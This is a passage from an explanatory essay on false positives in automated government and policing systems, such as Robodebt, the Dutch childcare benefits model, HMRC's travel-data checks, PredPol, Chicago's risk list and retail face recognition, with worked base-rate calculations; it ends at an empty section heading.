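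Before an average could create a debt, the agency wrote to the person, pointing out the difference from the tax data and asking them to confirm or correct it. If they sent too little evidence or none, the system assumed that they had earned the averaged amounts. The scheme reached back to the 2010–11 tax year, as the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) notes, so people had to find bank statements or old employers' payslips from several years earlier. As in Michigan, the burden of proof had moved to the claimant. When the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan judged the American version, it found that spreading earnings is not inherently a problem as a way to investigate an overpayment, but that a fraud finding based on it alone is "neither fair nor impartial".

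According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, roughly A$4,100 each, and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. These debts lacked a proper legal basis, but when the agency later recalculated some of them from better evidence, it found that some people owed at least as much as it had collected from them. The totals also exclude people who answered the first letter with real income figures and received a debt based on those. The totals therefore can't be used to calculate the system's precision, but the case against Robodebt doesn't depend on it, because the government could not show that any debt based only on averaging was real.

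In November 2019 the government conceded in a test case that such a debt was invalid. It then withdrew the debts and promised refunds, and in 2021 it settled a class action for A$112 million. The judge who approved that settlement thought the evidence pointed to a massive blunder rather than deliberate lawbreaking. Documents released by the royal commission made that harder to believe. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. In June 2026 the court approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, which for the first time covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died partly because of Robodebt. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) puts the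 total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, compared with the A$1.7 billion that the wider budget package was supposed to save.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies publish the business rules behind automated decisions so that independent experts can check them. This would probably have been enough to reveal Robodebt's flaw, because a reader can see it by applying the rule to one example of a person with irregular work.

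### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch system's rules would have been harder to read, because some of them had been learned from data. The Dutch tax authority paid parents an advance toward childcare costs and later checked whether they had been entitled to it. From 2013, it used a risk classification model, trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications, to give each application a risk score. Officials then examined the highest-scoring applications.

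The model scored applicants partly on whether they were Dutch citizens, so a parent without Dutch citizenship was more likely to be investigated than a citizen whose application was otherwise the same. Yet foreign parents who lived in the country lawfully could be just as entitled to the benefit. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that the tax authority had used nationality in its searches for organized fraud and had kept records of dual nationality that it should have deleted. The regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million the following year.

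Inputs of this kind can also seem more predictive than they are. If officials check one group more often, they will find more mistakes in that group, even if every group makes mistakes at the same rate. A model trained on the results may then learn that the group is risky. This is a general risk of training on past enforcement, but it is hard to say how much it affected the Dutch scores.

A high score led to scrutiny but did not itself create a debt. The way the tax authority recovered money ruined families. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and if they could not prove that they had paid their full share, the authority reclaimed the entire benefit for the year. Suppose a family received €10,000 toward a bill of €12,000 and could document only €1,500 of its own €2,000. Under a proportionate rule, the authority would have recognized €11,500 of the costs and reclaimed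 about €420, but under the all-or-nothing rule it reclaimed the full €10,000. A missing receipt or signature could have the same effect. The Council of State, the country's highest court for such cases, accepted this reading of the law until October 2019. Parents whom officials judged to have acted with intent or gross negligence were also refused an ordinary payment plan.

The model was only partly to blame for the scandal. Many of the parents came under suspicion because investigators suspected a childcare agency of fraud and stopped the benefits of the families who used it. Whether a parent was caught through an agency, a high score or an ordinary check, the recovery rule then did the same damage. Gilman (2026), in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, discusses the Dutch case together with MiDAS and Robodebt as "robo-adjudication". The label fits the Dutch case less well, because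 officials handled the files that the model selected, and a harsh legal rule that did not depend on automation set the size of the debts.

The government first estimated that about 26,000 parents had been wronged, and the number who qualified for redress later grew considerably. These figures count people harmed by the authority's treatment rather than false positives from the model, so they are weak evidence of the model's precision. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, and the state offered wronged parents at least €30,000 each.

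### HMRC's travel data

HMRC had the best start of the four agencies because it knew its data were weak, built a check to compensate, and got good results from its pilot. The National Audit Office reported that HMRC and the Home Office knew the data had other limits besides including journeys that never took place. Britain did not collect border data on people leaving, and the Home Office could not share data on arrivals through the same systems. The matching covered only flights, so someone who flew out and came home by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel seemed never to have returned. The Home Office told HMRC that the data could not prove where anyone lived and were only a starting point for further enquiries.

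In the 2024 pilot, HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants and got back 4,262 who seemed to have been abroad for 12 weeks or longer. It removed a few for reasons such as a death or an existing enquiry. Experienced staff then searched payroll tax records for signs of continuing employment in Britain, and removed another 527. HMRC suspended the payments of the remaining 3,656 and asked for evidence. The random sample makes it possible to estimate the rates better than the rollout does. At least 2,245 of the 200,000, or 1.1%, were ineligible, and HMRC wrongly suspended 1,411, a false-positive rate of about 0.7%. (The rollout's 0.2% is lower partly because HMRC had not yet opened enquiries on many of the matches it had received.)

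Even with the check in place, nearly two in five of the families whose payments were suspended in the pilot were eligible. But HMRC saw the high share of ineligible claimants as support for suspending payments immediately.

At a workshop in May 2025, staff decided to remove the payroll check before the rollout because they considered it too complicated for temporary workers. This made an existing weakness worse. The search window also grew from one year to five without anyone deciding to change it. HMRC noticed this only after the rollout had begun, because the share of claimants who matched had stayed about the same.

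| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Confirmed eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Cleared by payroll records | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Not yet settled in April 2026 | 0 | 628 (3%) |
| Payments suspended at the outset | 3,656 | 23,794 |

The pilot's success rate appears as 61% when the 2,245 ineligible claimants are divided by the enquiries HMRC opened, and as 54% when they are divided by all the matches it investigated, including those the payroll check removed. The rollout had no such check at the start, so the fair comparison is between its 38% and the pilot's 54%.

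Based on the table, if HMRC had cleared the 5,327 cases before writing to anyone, it would have opened 18,467 enquiries, 49% of them involving an ineligible claimant. The missing check therefore explains roughly half of the fall from 61% to 38%. Accepting proof by phone, which HMRC blames for the drop, probably let some ineligible claimants through. But the longer window must have added errors too, since it flagged some parents for an absence that ended before the child was born. The auditors' numbers don't show how much each of these two causes contributed.

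The best single estimate is that HMRC wrongly suspended payments to about 14,000 families. Three figures are in circulation, and they are consistent with one another. The lowest, 8,829, counts only families whose eligibility HMRC confirmed through an enquiry. Adding the 5,327 whose payments it restored after looking at payroll records gives 14,156, or 59% of the total, and HMRC describes this whole group as eligible. Those 5,327 cases are somewhat uncertain, because a job in Britain is good evidence of living there but not proof. The highest possible figure is 14,784, which assumes that all 628 open cases end in the claimant's favor. That is unlikely, since HMRC had initially ruled against 507 of them. Adding those 507 to the 9,010 cases confirmed as ineligible explains why HMRC's savings estimate refers to around 9,500 ineligible claims.

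HMRC opened only about 2,000 enquiries in the first seven weeks. By mid-September the first 650 or so claimants had had their month to reply, and HMRC could have compared their results with the pilot's before opening more. Instead it increased the number of new enquiries fivefold that week. Around mid-October it recognized that it had to act, but it still opened 5,240 enquiries in the week beginning October 20, more than in any other week. It then trained the temporary staff to run a simplified payroll check, and by mid-November it had restored all 5,327 payments. Temporary staff could have run this simplified check from the start, which undercuts the original reason for dropping the payroll check.

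By April 2026, HMRC had paid a total of £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, about one in 280 of the families whose benefits it wrongly suspended. HMRC has cited this low figure as a sign of how claimants fared, but it paid only those who could show financial loss or distress, so the total reflects who complained more than who went short of money.

The second rollout, which began in March 2026, corrected most of the known faults. HMRC restored the payroll check at the start and added ferry and Channel Tunnel records. It excluded people from Northern Ireland who had traveled to Ireland, as well as parents whose child was born after the absence. It cut the first form from as many as 73 questions to 15 and asked for two proofs of residence instead of four. A separate team checked the handling of every case. For a few weeks HMRC also excluded Northern Irish claimants who had traveled elsewhere,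 then included them again after finding that they were ineligible about as often as claimants in the rest of the UK.

These changes should improve precision, but the auditors reported in June 2026, too early to measure it. The month's notice before a suspension may matter more, because it helps even when the matching is wrong. A family that HMRC flags by mistake now has to fill in a form, and loses its payments only if it doesn't reply in time or can't convince HMRC that it still lives in the country.

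## Did predictive policing predict crime?

HMRC could eventually establish whether a family had moved abroad. Police departments have more trouble checking software's crime forecasts, because a patrol in the right place may prevent the crime that would have proved the forecast correct.

Some predictive policing systems divide a city into small boxes and list those where crime is most likely during the next shift. Others score people on their risk of committing or suffering violence. A false positive is a listed box where no crime happens, or a person rated high-risk who neither commits nor suffers violence. A wrong forecast of a place can lead to unnecessary stops and searches there, but it doesn't identify a suspect, unlike the false face recognition matches that have led police to arrest the wrong people.

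### How PredPol ranks places

The best-known forecasts of places came from PredPol, an American company that renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe the underlying model, which comes from the study of earthquakes. Some regions have more earthquakes than others, and each earthquake makes aftershocks nearby more likely for a while. The model treats crimes such as burglary in the same way. It gives the expected rate of crime in box n at time t as

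λ_n(t) = μ_n + Σ θ ω e^(−ω(t − t_i)),

where the sum covers every earlier crime in the box and t_i is the time of each. The background rate μ_n is high in boxes with a lot of crime over the past year. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω determines how fast that effect fades.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a box's background rate is 0.01 crimes a day, θ is 0.2, and ω is 0.1 per day. A burglary adds θω = 0.02 to the rate, tripling it to 0.03. The rate falls to about 0.02 after a week and is almost back to the background rate after a month.

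Nobody can observe which crimes are aftershocks, so the software estimates it. It starts with initial values for the three parameters and calculates the probability that each earlier crime triggered each later one. It then uses those probabilities to improve the parameter values, and repeats both steps until the values stop changing much. This is machine learning only in a modest sense, since the software fits a short formula to crime records and uses no information about residents. In the Los Angeles trial, the software ran this process every morning and mapped the 20 highest-ranking boxes for each shift, each 150 meters square.

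### The Plainfield test

*Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (The Markup, 2023) tested 23,631 of the company's forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people. Each forecast named a type of crime, a box about 500 feet on each side, and a shift of 11 hours and 15 minutes. Fewer than 100 matched a crime later reported to the police, a precision of less than half a percent.

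The test left out boxes that police had patrolled. If an officer visits a box and no crime occurs, the forecast may have been wrong or the officer may have deterred the crime, and there is no way to tell which from the records. Reporters had obtained the company's forecasts for 38 police departments from an unprotected server, but only Plainfield supplied enough data on where its officers had been. Its officers had visited 129 of 23,760 boxes, and officials said even those visits were coincidental. Because the department wasn't using the software, almost all of its forecasts could be tested. Including the 129 visited boxes barely changed the results.

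The Markup matched forecasts to crimes generously. It enlarged the boxes to 600 feet to allow for imprecise addresses, and when two overlapping forecasts covered the same crime, it counted both as correct. Even so, 0.6% of forecasts for robbery and aggravated assault were correct, and 0.1% of those for burglary.

These numbers sound damning, but a low hit rate alone does not show that a model is useless. Serious crimes are rare, and a box is small. The proper comparison is with boxes placed at random, which would match a crime at a rate of about

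N × (a ÷ A) × (h ÷ H),

where N is the number of crimes in the period, a the area of a box, A the area of the city, h the length of a shift and H the length of the whole period. Plainfield had 139 reported robberies and aggravated assaults in 297 days. A 600-foot box is 0.0129 square miles, and the city covers about six. Random boxes would therefore have scored

139 × (0.0129 ÷ 6) × (11.25 ÷ 7,128) ≈ 0.05%.

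| | Robbery and aggravated assault | Burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 5,722 | 10,141 |
| Crimes reported | 139 | 116 |
| Crimes that a forecast matched | 20 | 8 |
| Share of forecasts that were correct | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Share correct if boxes were random | 0.05% | 0.04% |
| Highest possible share, if each crime counts once | 2.4% | 1.1% |

For robbery and assault, the software did about 12 times better than chance, or seven times if each crime counts only once. The Markup's description of it as "slightly better than blindly throwing darts at a map" is too harsh for these crimes. It is fairer for burglary, where the software matched eight crimes and random boxes would have matched about four, a difference that could be luck. Even with perfect foresight, few forecasts could have been correct, because the company issued about 40 for every robbery or assault and nearly 90 for every burglary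 (last row of the table).

Random boxes are also a weak baseline, because crime clusters and police officers know roughly where. The Markup cites research from Seattle in which half of all reported incidents over 14 years happened on 4.5% of the city's blocks. Predicting crime only on those blocks would beat chance by a factor of 11, about as much as the software did for robbery. The research covers a different city, and the researchers identified the worst blocks afterwards, but the comparison suggests that the software may have given Plainfield's officers little information they didn't already have. Comparing the software with a ranking of boxes by past crimes would settle the matter, and The Markup has published the data and code needed to do it.

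Only one in 179 robbery and assault forecasts was correct, even though each covered a shift of more than 11 hours. An officer who spent 20 minutes in each box would have been present for a crime about once in 6,000 visits. Patrols are meant to deter crime more than to witness it, so the value of the forecasts depends on whether crime falls when police follow them.

### Did crime fall?

Mohler and colleagues tested whether a model could predict burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. On each of 510 days, the model and a human crime analyst separately produced maps of boxes in the same style. Officers received one of the two maps, chosen at random. Neither the officers nor their commanders knew there were two kinds of map.

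The model made better forecasts than the analysts. In the Southwest division, the model's boxes contained 4.7% of the crimes and the analyst's contained 2.1%, counting only days when officers were not using the map being measured. Random boxes would be expected to contain 1.0%. In two police districts in Kent, England, the model's forecasts captured 9.8% and 6.8% of crimes, while the analyst's captured 6.8% and 4.0%.

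It is less clear whether the aftershock part of the formula explains the model's advantage. The Los Angeles analysts followed recent crimes, so only 27% of the Southwest analyst's boxes reappeared the next day. By comparison, 97% of the model's boxes reappeared the next day, and 62% were still there a month later. Much of the model's advantage may have come from staying with places that had long records of crime, which a department can do with a year of crime counts and a spreadsheet. Mohler and colleagues found that the model beat maps of the past three and seven days, but they did not compare it with a map of the past year. They cite other work in which statistical models outperformed standard hot-spot maps.

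The best-known result is that patrols using the model's map reduced crime by 7.4%, or 4.3 crimes per division per week. This estimate compares those patrols with no patrols in the boxes, not with the analysts' patrols. It comes from a regression of each day's crimes on the minutes officers spent in the boxes. On the model's days, 1,000 minutes of patrol were associated with about one fewer crime. On the analysts' days, the drop was about half as large and not statistically significant. But the difference between the two estimates is smaller than its standard error, so the regression provides little evidence that the model's map prevented more crime than the analysts did.

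The random draw decided which map officers carried but not how long they spent in the boxes. On a day with many crimes, emergency calls leave less time for patrols, which would make patrols seem to reduce crime even if they had no effect. Comparing all the model's days with all the analysts' days avoids this problem. In the Foothill division, there were 346 crimes on the model's 62 days and 347 on the analyst's 62 days. North Hollywood averaged 8.7 crimes a day on the model's days and 8.9 on the analyst's. Southwest's published totals leave out some of the analyst's shifts, so they don't allow the same comparison. The researchers disclosed that two of them had co-founded PredPol and three others sat on its advisory board.

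An experiment in Shreveport, Louisiana, compared a statistical forecast with an ordinary map of recent crime. The police department built a logistic regression model that used past crimes, calls about disorder, juvenile arrests and other data to estimate the chance of at least one property crime in each 400-foot cell over the next month. In 2012, three randomly chosen districts sent overtime patrols to the cells the model had marked, while three similar districts sent theirs to recent clusters of crime. *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (RAND, 2014) found no statistically significant difference in crime between the two groups over the seven months of the experiment.

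The forecasts may still have had some value, because an experiment with six districts and few crimes a month could easily have missed a real effect. The districts never held the monthly meetings at which they were supposed to agree on tactics, and patrol hours fell by more than 60%. In the two districts that put in the most effort, property crime over the first four months was 35% lower than in their comparison districts, but the difference did not last. Officers there credited their own way of working, such as interviewing neighbors after a burglary. Some looked at a new map and said they already knew where the hot spots were.

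A larger experiment in Philadelphia also had too few crimes to give a clear result. *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) reports on 20 police districts that tried different responses to crime forecasts from commercial software. Marked cars in the forecast areas were associated with roughly three fewer property crimes per district over three months, a difference that could have been due to chance. Unmarked cars brought no benefit, and neither did only telling officers about the areas. The experiment varied the patrols but not the maps, so it could not show whether the software chose better areas than an analyst would have. None of these trials has shown that better forecasts reduced crime more than ordinary hot-spot policing, which is supported by good evidence.

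### Chicago's list of people

In March 2013 the Chicago Police Department sent its district commanders the first version of the Strategic Subject List, which named 426 people at high risk of being killed. The Illinois Institute of Technology had built the simple model behind it. For each person, the model counted how often police had arrested them together with someone who later became a homicide victim, or with an associate of such a victim. Recent arrests counted for more. Headquarters reviewed the results and chose the final names.

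*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) followed the 426 people on the list for a year. Three of Chicago's 405 homicide victims in that time were on the list. People on it therefore had a 0.7% risk of being killed, more than 200 times that of residents without a criminal record. But this was only about twice the risk for the 17,754 other people with a similar link to a homicide victim, and three deaths are too few to make even that comparison reliable. As in Plainfield, the model could be much better than chance and still wrong about almost everyone it picked.

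The list did not protect the people on it either. Saunders and colleagues compared them with similar people whom the police had left off, and found no significant difference in how many became victims of shootings or homicides. But those on the list were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, though this figure rests on nine arrests. According to the police, this was because officers searched the list for suspects after a shooting, although the model was meant to find potential victims. Commanders had received almost no guidance on how to help the people listed, and most just told officers to contact them.

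The developers reported that 29% of the top 400 people on a later, improved version of the model were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That figure includes shooters as well as victims, so it can't be compared with the 0.7%. Outsiders also had little chance to check it. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found that nobody at the department or RAND had evaluated versions 2 to 5. When RAND published its evaluation of version 1, the department announced that it was already using version 5.

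By July 2018 the department had scored 399,412 people, because it now gave a score to everyone arrested in the four years before the calculation. A single arrest for a nonviolent offense could be enough to get a score, but gunshot victims with no arrests didn't get one. The department did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, although they were supposed to cover the next 18 months. Any officer could see the scores, and officers wrote them into arrest reports. One commander guessed that 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but the department's data listed 16% as confirmed members. The scoring method also counted an arrest as evidence even if a court had acquitted the person.

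### How patrols create their own evidence

Predictions based on arrest data can also reinforce themselves. People on Chicago's first list had more contact with the police afterwards, which can lead to arrests, and arrests raised scores in later versions of the model. Forecasts of where crime will happen have the same problem, because police find more crime where they patrol. If the software bases its forecasts on the crime they find, it directs them back to the same places.

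*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows how a small difference in crime rates can send nearly all patrols to one neighborhood. It models one officer and two neighborhoods, A and B, using an urn that holds a red ball for every recorded crime in A and a black ball for every recorded crime in B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching neighborhood. If she finds a crime there, she adds another ball of that color. If she finds a crime on 10% of her visits to A and 11% of her visits to B, then B has about 52% of the crime and should get about 52% of the patrols. Instead, B's share approaches 100%, because each crime she finds in a neighborhood makes her more likely to return there, and she learns nothing about the neighborhood she doesn't visit. If the two rates are equal, the long-run split depends on the balls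 in the urn at the start and on chance.

Reports from residents weaken the loop because they come in regardless of where the officer is. If reports and crimes found by police carry equal weight, the formula in the paper gives A 46% of the patrols in this example, close to its 48% of the crime. The distortion grows when the neighborhoods differ more. With rates of 10% and 20%, A has a third of the crime but gets 27% of the patrols. Correcting the data for how often police visit each area can remove the remaining bias.

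The feedback loop should therefore matter most for offenses that police discover themselves, such as drug possession, and less for burglary or car theft, which victims usually report. In an influential simulation of PredPol in Oakland, California, the software kept sending police back to the same neighborhoods, but that simulation used drug crime and the Los Angeles trial did not. Victims' reports are also biased, because some groups call the police more often than others.

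A feedback loop can also make a model appear more accurate than it is. If an officer finds drugs in a forecast box, the forecast counts as correct, while the same offense in an unpatrolled box goes unrecorded. This is another reason to test forecasts where the police did not follow them, as The Markup did in Plainfield.

Replacing the software with ordinary hot-spot maps does not remove the feedback loop, since the maps rely on the same records. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore using PredPol and using hot-spot maps. PredPol was more accurate and less biased on average over that period, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer one. In some simulations the bias led to too many patrols in white neighborhoods, the opposite of what earlier studies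 of other cities had found. Baltimore's police had used predictive tools since about 2018 without a local test of this kind.

The Markup's earlier investigation, published with Gizmodo in 2021, found that the company's forecasts disproportionately targeted low-income, Black and Latino neighborhoods across the 38 jurisdictions. It is impossible to tell from the forecasts alone how much of this disparity came from a feedback loop, differences in reporting or differences in crime.

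### Why departments bought the tools and dropped them

Police departments had understandable reasons to try predictive policing. Shreveport's police wanted to prevent clusters of crime instead of responding to them. Analysts in the Los Angeles trial spent an hour and a half to two hours a day making maps by hand. The software made its maps automatically, so it would have saved work even if its forecasts were only as good as the analysts'. Price was hardly an obstacle either. Plainfield paid $20,500 for the first year and $15,500 for an extension, and Chicago had $3.8 million in federal grants for its risk models. Like many buyers in other fields, Plainfield seems not to have measured the results.

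Many officers ignored the product. "I don't believe we really used it that often, if at all," Captain David Guarino of the Plainfield police told The Markup, and he said that was why the department got rid of it. A former Plainfield sergeant had praised the software on the company's website, though, and said he had trained more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes it predicted. In Elgin, Illinois, officers thought the forecasts resembled their own hunches. When the department complained, the company warned that its product "may not be particularly effective in communities that have little crime".

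Chicago's program ended on November 1, 2019, a month after its federal grant ended. That August, the police department still had not obtained the model from the university that ran it, so it could not have continued the program alone. The program had continued for three years after the evaluation of its first version was published, which suggests that the loss of funding had more to do with its end than the evaluation did.

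Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detection system ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved its customers to SoundThinking's own patrol-management product. SoundThinking said it had not bought Geolitica's crime-prediction code, but in 2018 it had acquired HunchLab, a competing forecasting product. Before closing, Geolitica had begun to sell cheaper packages without forecasts, in which departments chose the patrol areas and the software tracked where officers went.

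Other cities have used similar data for purposes besides patrol. An analysis in Newark, New Jersey, compared crime with land use and found that many aggravated assaults happened in vacant lots. A housing organization used the results to decide where to build, and community groups turned some city-owned lots into well-lit green spaces. Errors in this kind of forecast matter less, because a new park does little harm even if the predicted assaults would never have happened.

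Police still use forecasting. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits, but it does not ban forecasts of where crime will occur. In Britain, *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) lists a knife-crime prediction model at West Midlands Police among deployed systems, and notes that little research exists on the accuracy of predictive crime maps.

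## Why do organizations skip the base-rate calculation?

Crime in Plainfield was so rare that few forecasts of it could have come true, however good the software. Any search for something rare has this problem. A deployer can estimate how bad it will be before launch, using three numbers and Bayes' rule, a formula from the eighteenth century:

precision = (p × s) ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f).

Here p is the base rate, s is the hit rate (the share of wanted people whom the system flags), and f is the false-positive rate. The product p × s is the share of all checks that produce a correct flag, and (1 − p) × f is the share that produce a false one.

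Suppose a chain of shops with face recognition receives a million visits, and 1 in 1,000 is by a person on the watchlist. The system catches 90% of these people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. The right-hand column changes only the base rate.

| | Listed people make 1 in 1,000 visits | Listed people make 1 in 10,000 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Visits by listed people | 1,000 | 100 |
| True alerts | 900 | 90 |
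| Visits by everyone else | 999,000 | 999,900 |
| False alerts | 999 | about 1,000 |
| Precision | 47% | 8% |

The software is the same in both columns, but in the second, eleven of every twelve alerts are about an innocent customer. To reach 90% precision there, the chain would need software that wrongly flags only 1 in 100,000 innocent customers, a hundredth of the current rate.

A better hit rate would hardly improve precision. *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (ID Tech Wire, 2024) reported that one of the best face recognition products tested by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) identified people "99.85 percent of the time". The test setting allowed one false match per 1,000 searches, the same 0.1% as in the example. Raising the hit rate in the right-hand column from 90% to 99.85% lifts the precision from 8% to 9%.

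Two police trials in London show how much the share of correct alerts depends on who walks past the camera. In Croydon, more than 470,000 people passed the cameras in six months. There was one false alert, and officers made 173 arrests, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. The British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at railway stations and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). One false alert in each place is too few to measure a rate, but the two systems seem to have flagged innocent people at similarly low rates. Yet almost every alert in Croydon was right, assuming that each arrest began with one. More wanted people probably walked past the cameras there, because the Metropolitan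 Police had chosen Croydon as a crime hotspot.

### The same sum on real counts

Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand supermarket group, tried face recognition in 25 stores from February to September 2024. The Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025) reports 225,972,004 scans, 1,742 alerts and 1,208 confirmed matches. Staff did not confirm the other 534 alerts, which amount to 31% of all alerts, or about one per 420,000 scans.

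Confirmed matches were also very rare, at about one in 187,000 scans, but they made up 69% of alerts. The worked example above is therefore too pessimistic for this system, which flagged so few people that most of its alerts were correct despite the tiny base rate.

Both error figures need caveats. The cameras scanned some people more than once per visit, so the error rate per visit must be higher than one in 420,000. If they scanned each shopper ten times per visit, it would be one in 42,000. The 31% may be too high, because an alert that nobody confirmed isn't necessarily false. Sagen, in *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, quotes the inquiry's full report on the store's records. In 70 cases, the notes didn't show whether the person was a match or whether staff had approached them. In another 31, staff had approached the person but hadn't recorded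 whether the match was right, and three more were unclear in other ways. Sagen adds these 104 to the 13 cases in which the inquiry thought the checks might have failed, and calls all 117 potential failures. If that is meant as an error count, it is too high, because a missing note doesn't show that the match was wrong.

Foodstuffs had earlier announced 1,747 alerts and one misidentification, and separately listed four customers whose identity staff had settled by talking to them. Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island’s facial recognition trial* pointed out that those four were also misidentifications, and that staff had approached only about half of the people flagged. The published numbers therefore support at least four error rates, depending on whether those four customers count as errors and whether the rate is calculated over all alerts or only the people staff approached.

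| Errors counted | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 534 unconfirmed alerts | 225,972,004 scans | 1 in 420,000 |
| 1 misidentification | 1,747 alerts | 1 in 1,750 |
| 5 misidentifications | about 875 people approached | 1 in 175 |
| 534 unconfirmed alerts | 1,742 alerts | about 1 in 3 |

The last row comes closest to measuring the software's precision, and the third comes closest to measuring the risk that staff approach the wrong person. That risk is lower because two employees had to check each match first. The top row is of little use for deciding how to treat a customer after an alert.

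### What a longer watchlist does to precision

By the earlier formula for face recognition in shops, false alerts grow roughly in proportion to the number of images on the watchlist. The effect on precision depends on whom the deployer adds. If the new people visit as often as those already listed, true and false alerts increase together and precision stays about the same. But suppose the watchlist in the left-hand column of the first table had 1,000 images, and the chain adds 9,000 images of people who never visit. The chain still gets 900 true alerts, but false alerts rise to almost 10,000 and precision drops from 47% to 8%. Entries for people who have moved away lower precision in the same way.

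*Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), by Britain's measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory, estimates how often the software wrongly flags passers-by with watchlists of different sizes. The test used video of 401 volunteers who had repeatedly walked past police cameras in ordinary London crowds. The estimated false alert rate was about one passer-by in 57,000 with 1,800 images on the watchlist and one in 5,700 with 18,000. The hit rate was 89% in both cases. But the laboratory ran its test with about 180,000 images and scaled the results down by assuming that false alerts are proportional to the length of the list, so the tenfold difference follows from that assumption and doesn't confirm it. The rates are also uncertain because only three volunteers triggered a false alert even on the full list.

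The assumption holds for most products. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* derives it for software that compares a face with each image in turn, and notes that a significant minority of algorithms work differently. Some of those adjust their scores so that the length of the watchlist doesn't affect the false-positive rate. A buyer has to ask which kind it is getting and what watchlist length any quoted false-positive rate assumes, since the rate means little without it.

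### Professionals get it wrong too

Many people do not realize there is anything to calculate. They tend to judge a flag by how good the test is and ignore the rarity of what it is meant to detect, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. Most of the evidence about professionals comes from medicine, where a positive test result corresponds to a flag.

Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, surveyed 553 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in primary care. One question was how likely a person who tests positive is to have a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000, if the test catches every case but also flags 5% of healthy people. The median answer was 95%, and the correct answer is 2%. Those who answered 95% had probably mistaken the share of healthy people whom the test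 clears for the share of positive results that are correct.

The survey also found that respondents overestimated the base rate itself. Their median estimate of the chance that a 45-year-old woman with no symptoms or special risk factors had breast cancer, before any test, was 5%, when the evidence puts it at 0.2% to 0.3%. Even a respondent who applied Bayes' rule perfectly to that estimate would have got the wrong answer. People who deal with the sick, or with thieves, every day may well overestimate how common they are. The Chicago commander who thought that 95% of the people with risk scores were gang members or associates made a similar mistake.

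Medical training offers limited protection against base-rate errors. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) reports a test of 30 German physicians and 56 students, who answered eight diagnostic problems and rated their certainty in each answer. Between 65% and 93% of participants got each problem wrong. The physicians did not do significantly better than the students, although specialists and senior physicians did better than residents. On a scale that rewards confidence in right answers and penalizes it in wrong ones, every group averaged below zero. The sample was small, and the physicians all came from two hospitals, but the confidence result matters for organizations because someone who is sure of the answer has no reason to ask for a calculation.

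How the numbers are presented strongly affects whether people get the calculation right. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* recounts an experiment in which Hoffrage and Gigerenzer asked 24 experienced physicians how likely a patient with a positive screening test was to have colon cancer. The physicians knew that the disease affects 0.3% of people, and that the test catches 50% of cases and wrongly flags 3% of healthy people. Their answers ranged from 1% to 99%. Another 24 physicians received the same facts as counts: of 10,000 people, 30 have cancer, 15 of those 30 test positive, and so do about 300 of the people without cancer. Sixteen of them worked out the correct answer, about 5%. Hefter and colleagues note that counts don't help everyone, but an organization could get much of the benefit by requiring any proposal for a flagging system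 to include a table of expected true and false flags.

These experiments tested individuals working alone on unfamiliar problems, mostly in medicine. A government department or a large retailer has months to prepare and can employ a statistician. Base-rate neglect explains fairly well why nobody at a meeting objects to a system that is "99.9% accurate", but it explains less well why an organization goes years without doing the calculation.

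### The flattering rate

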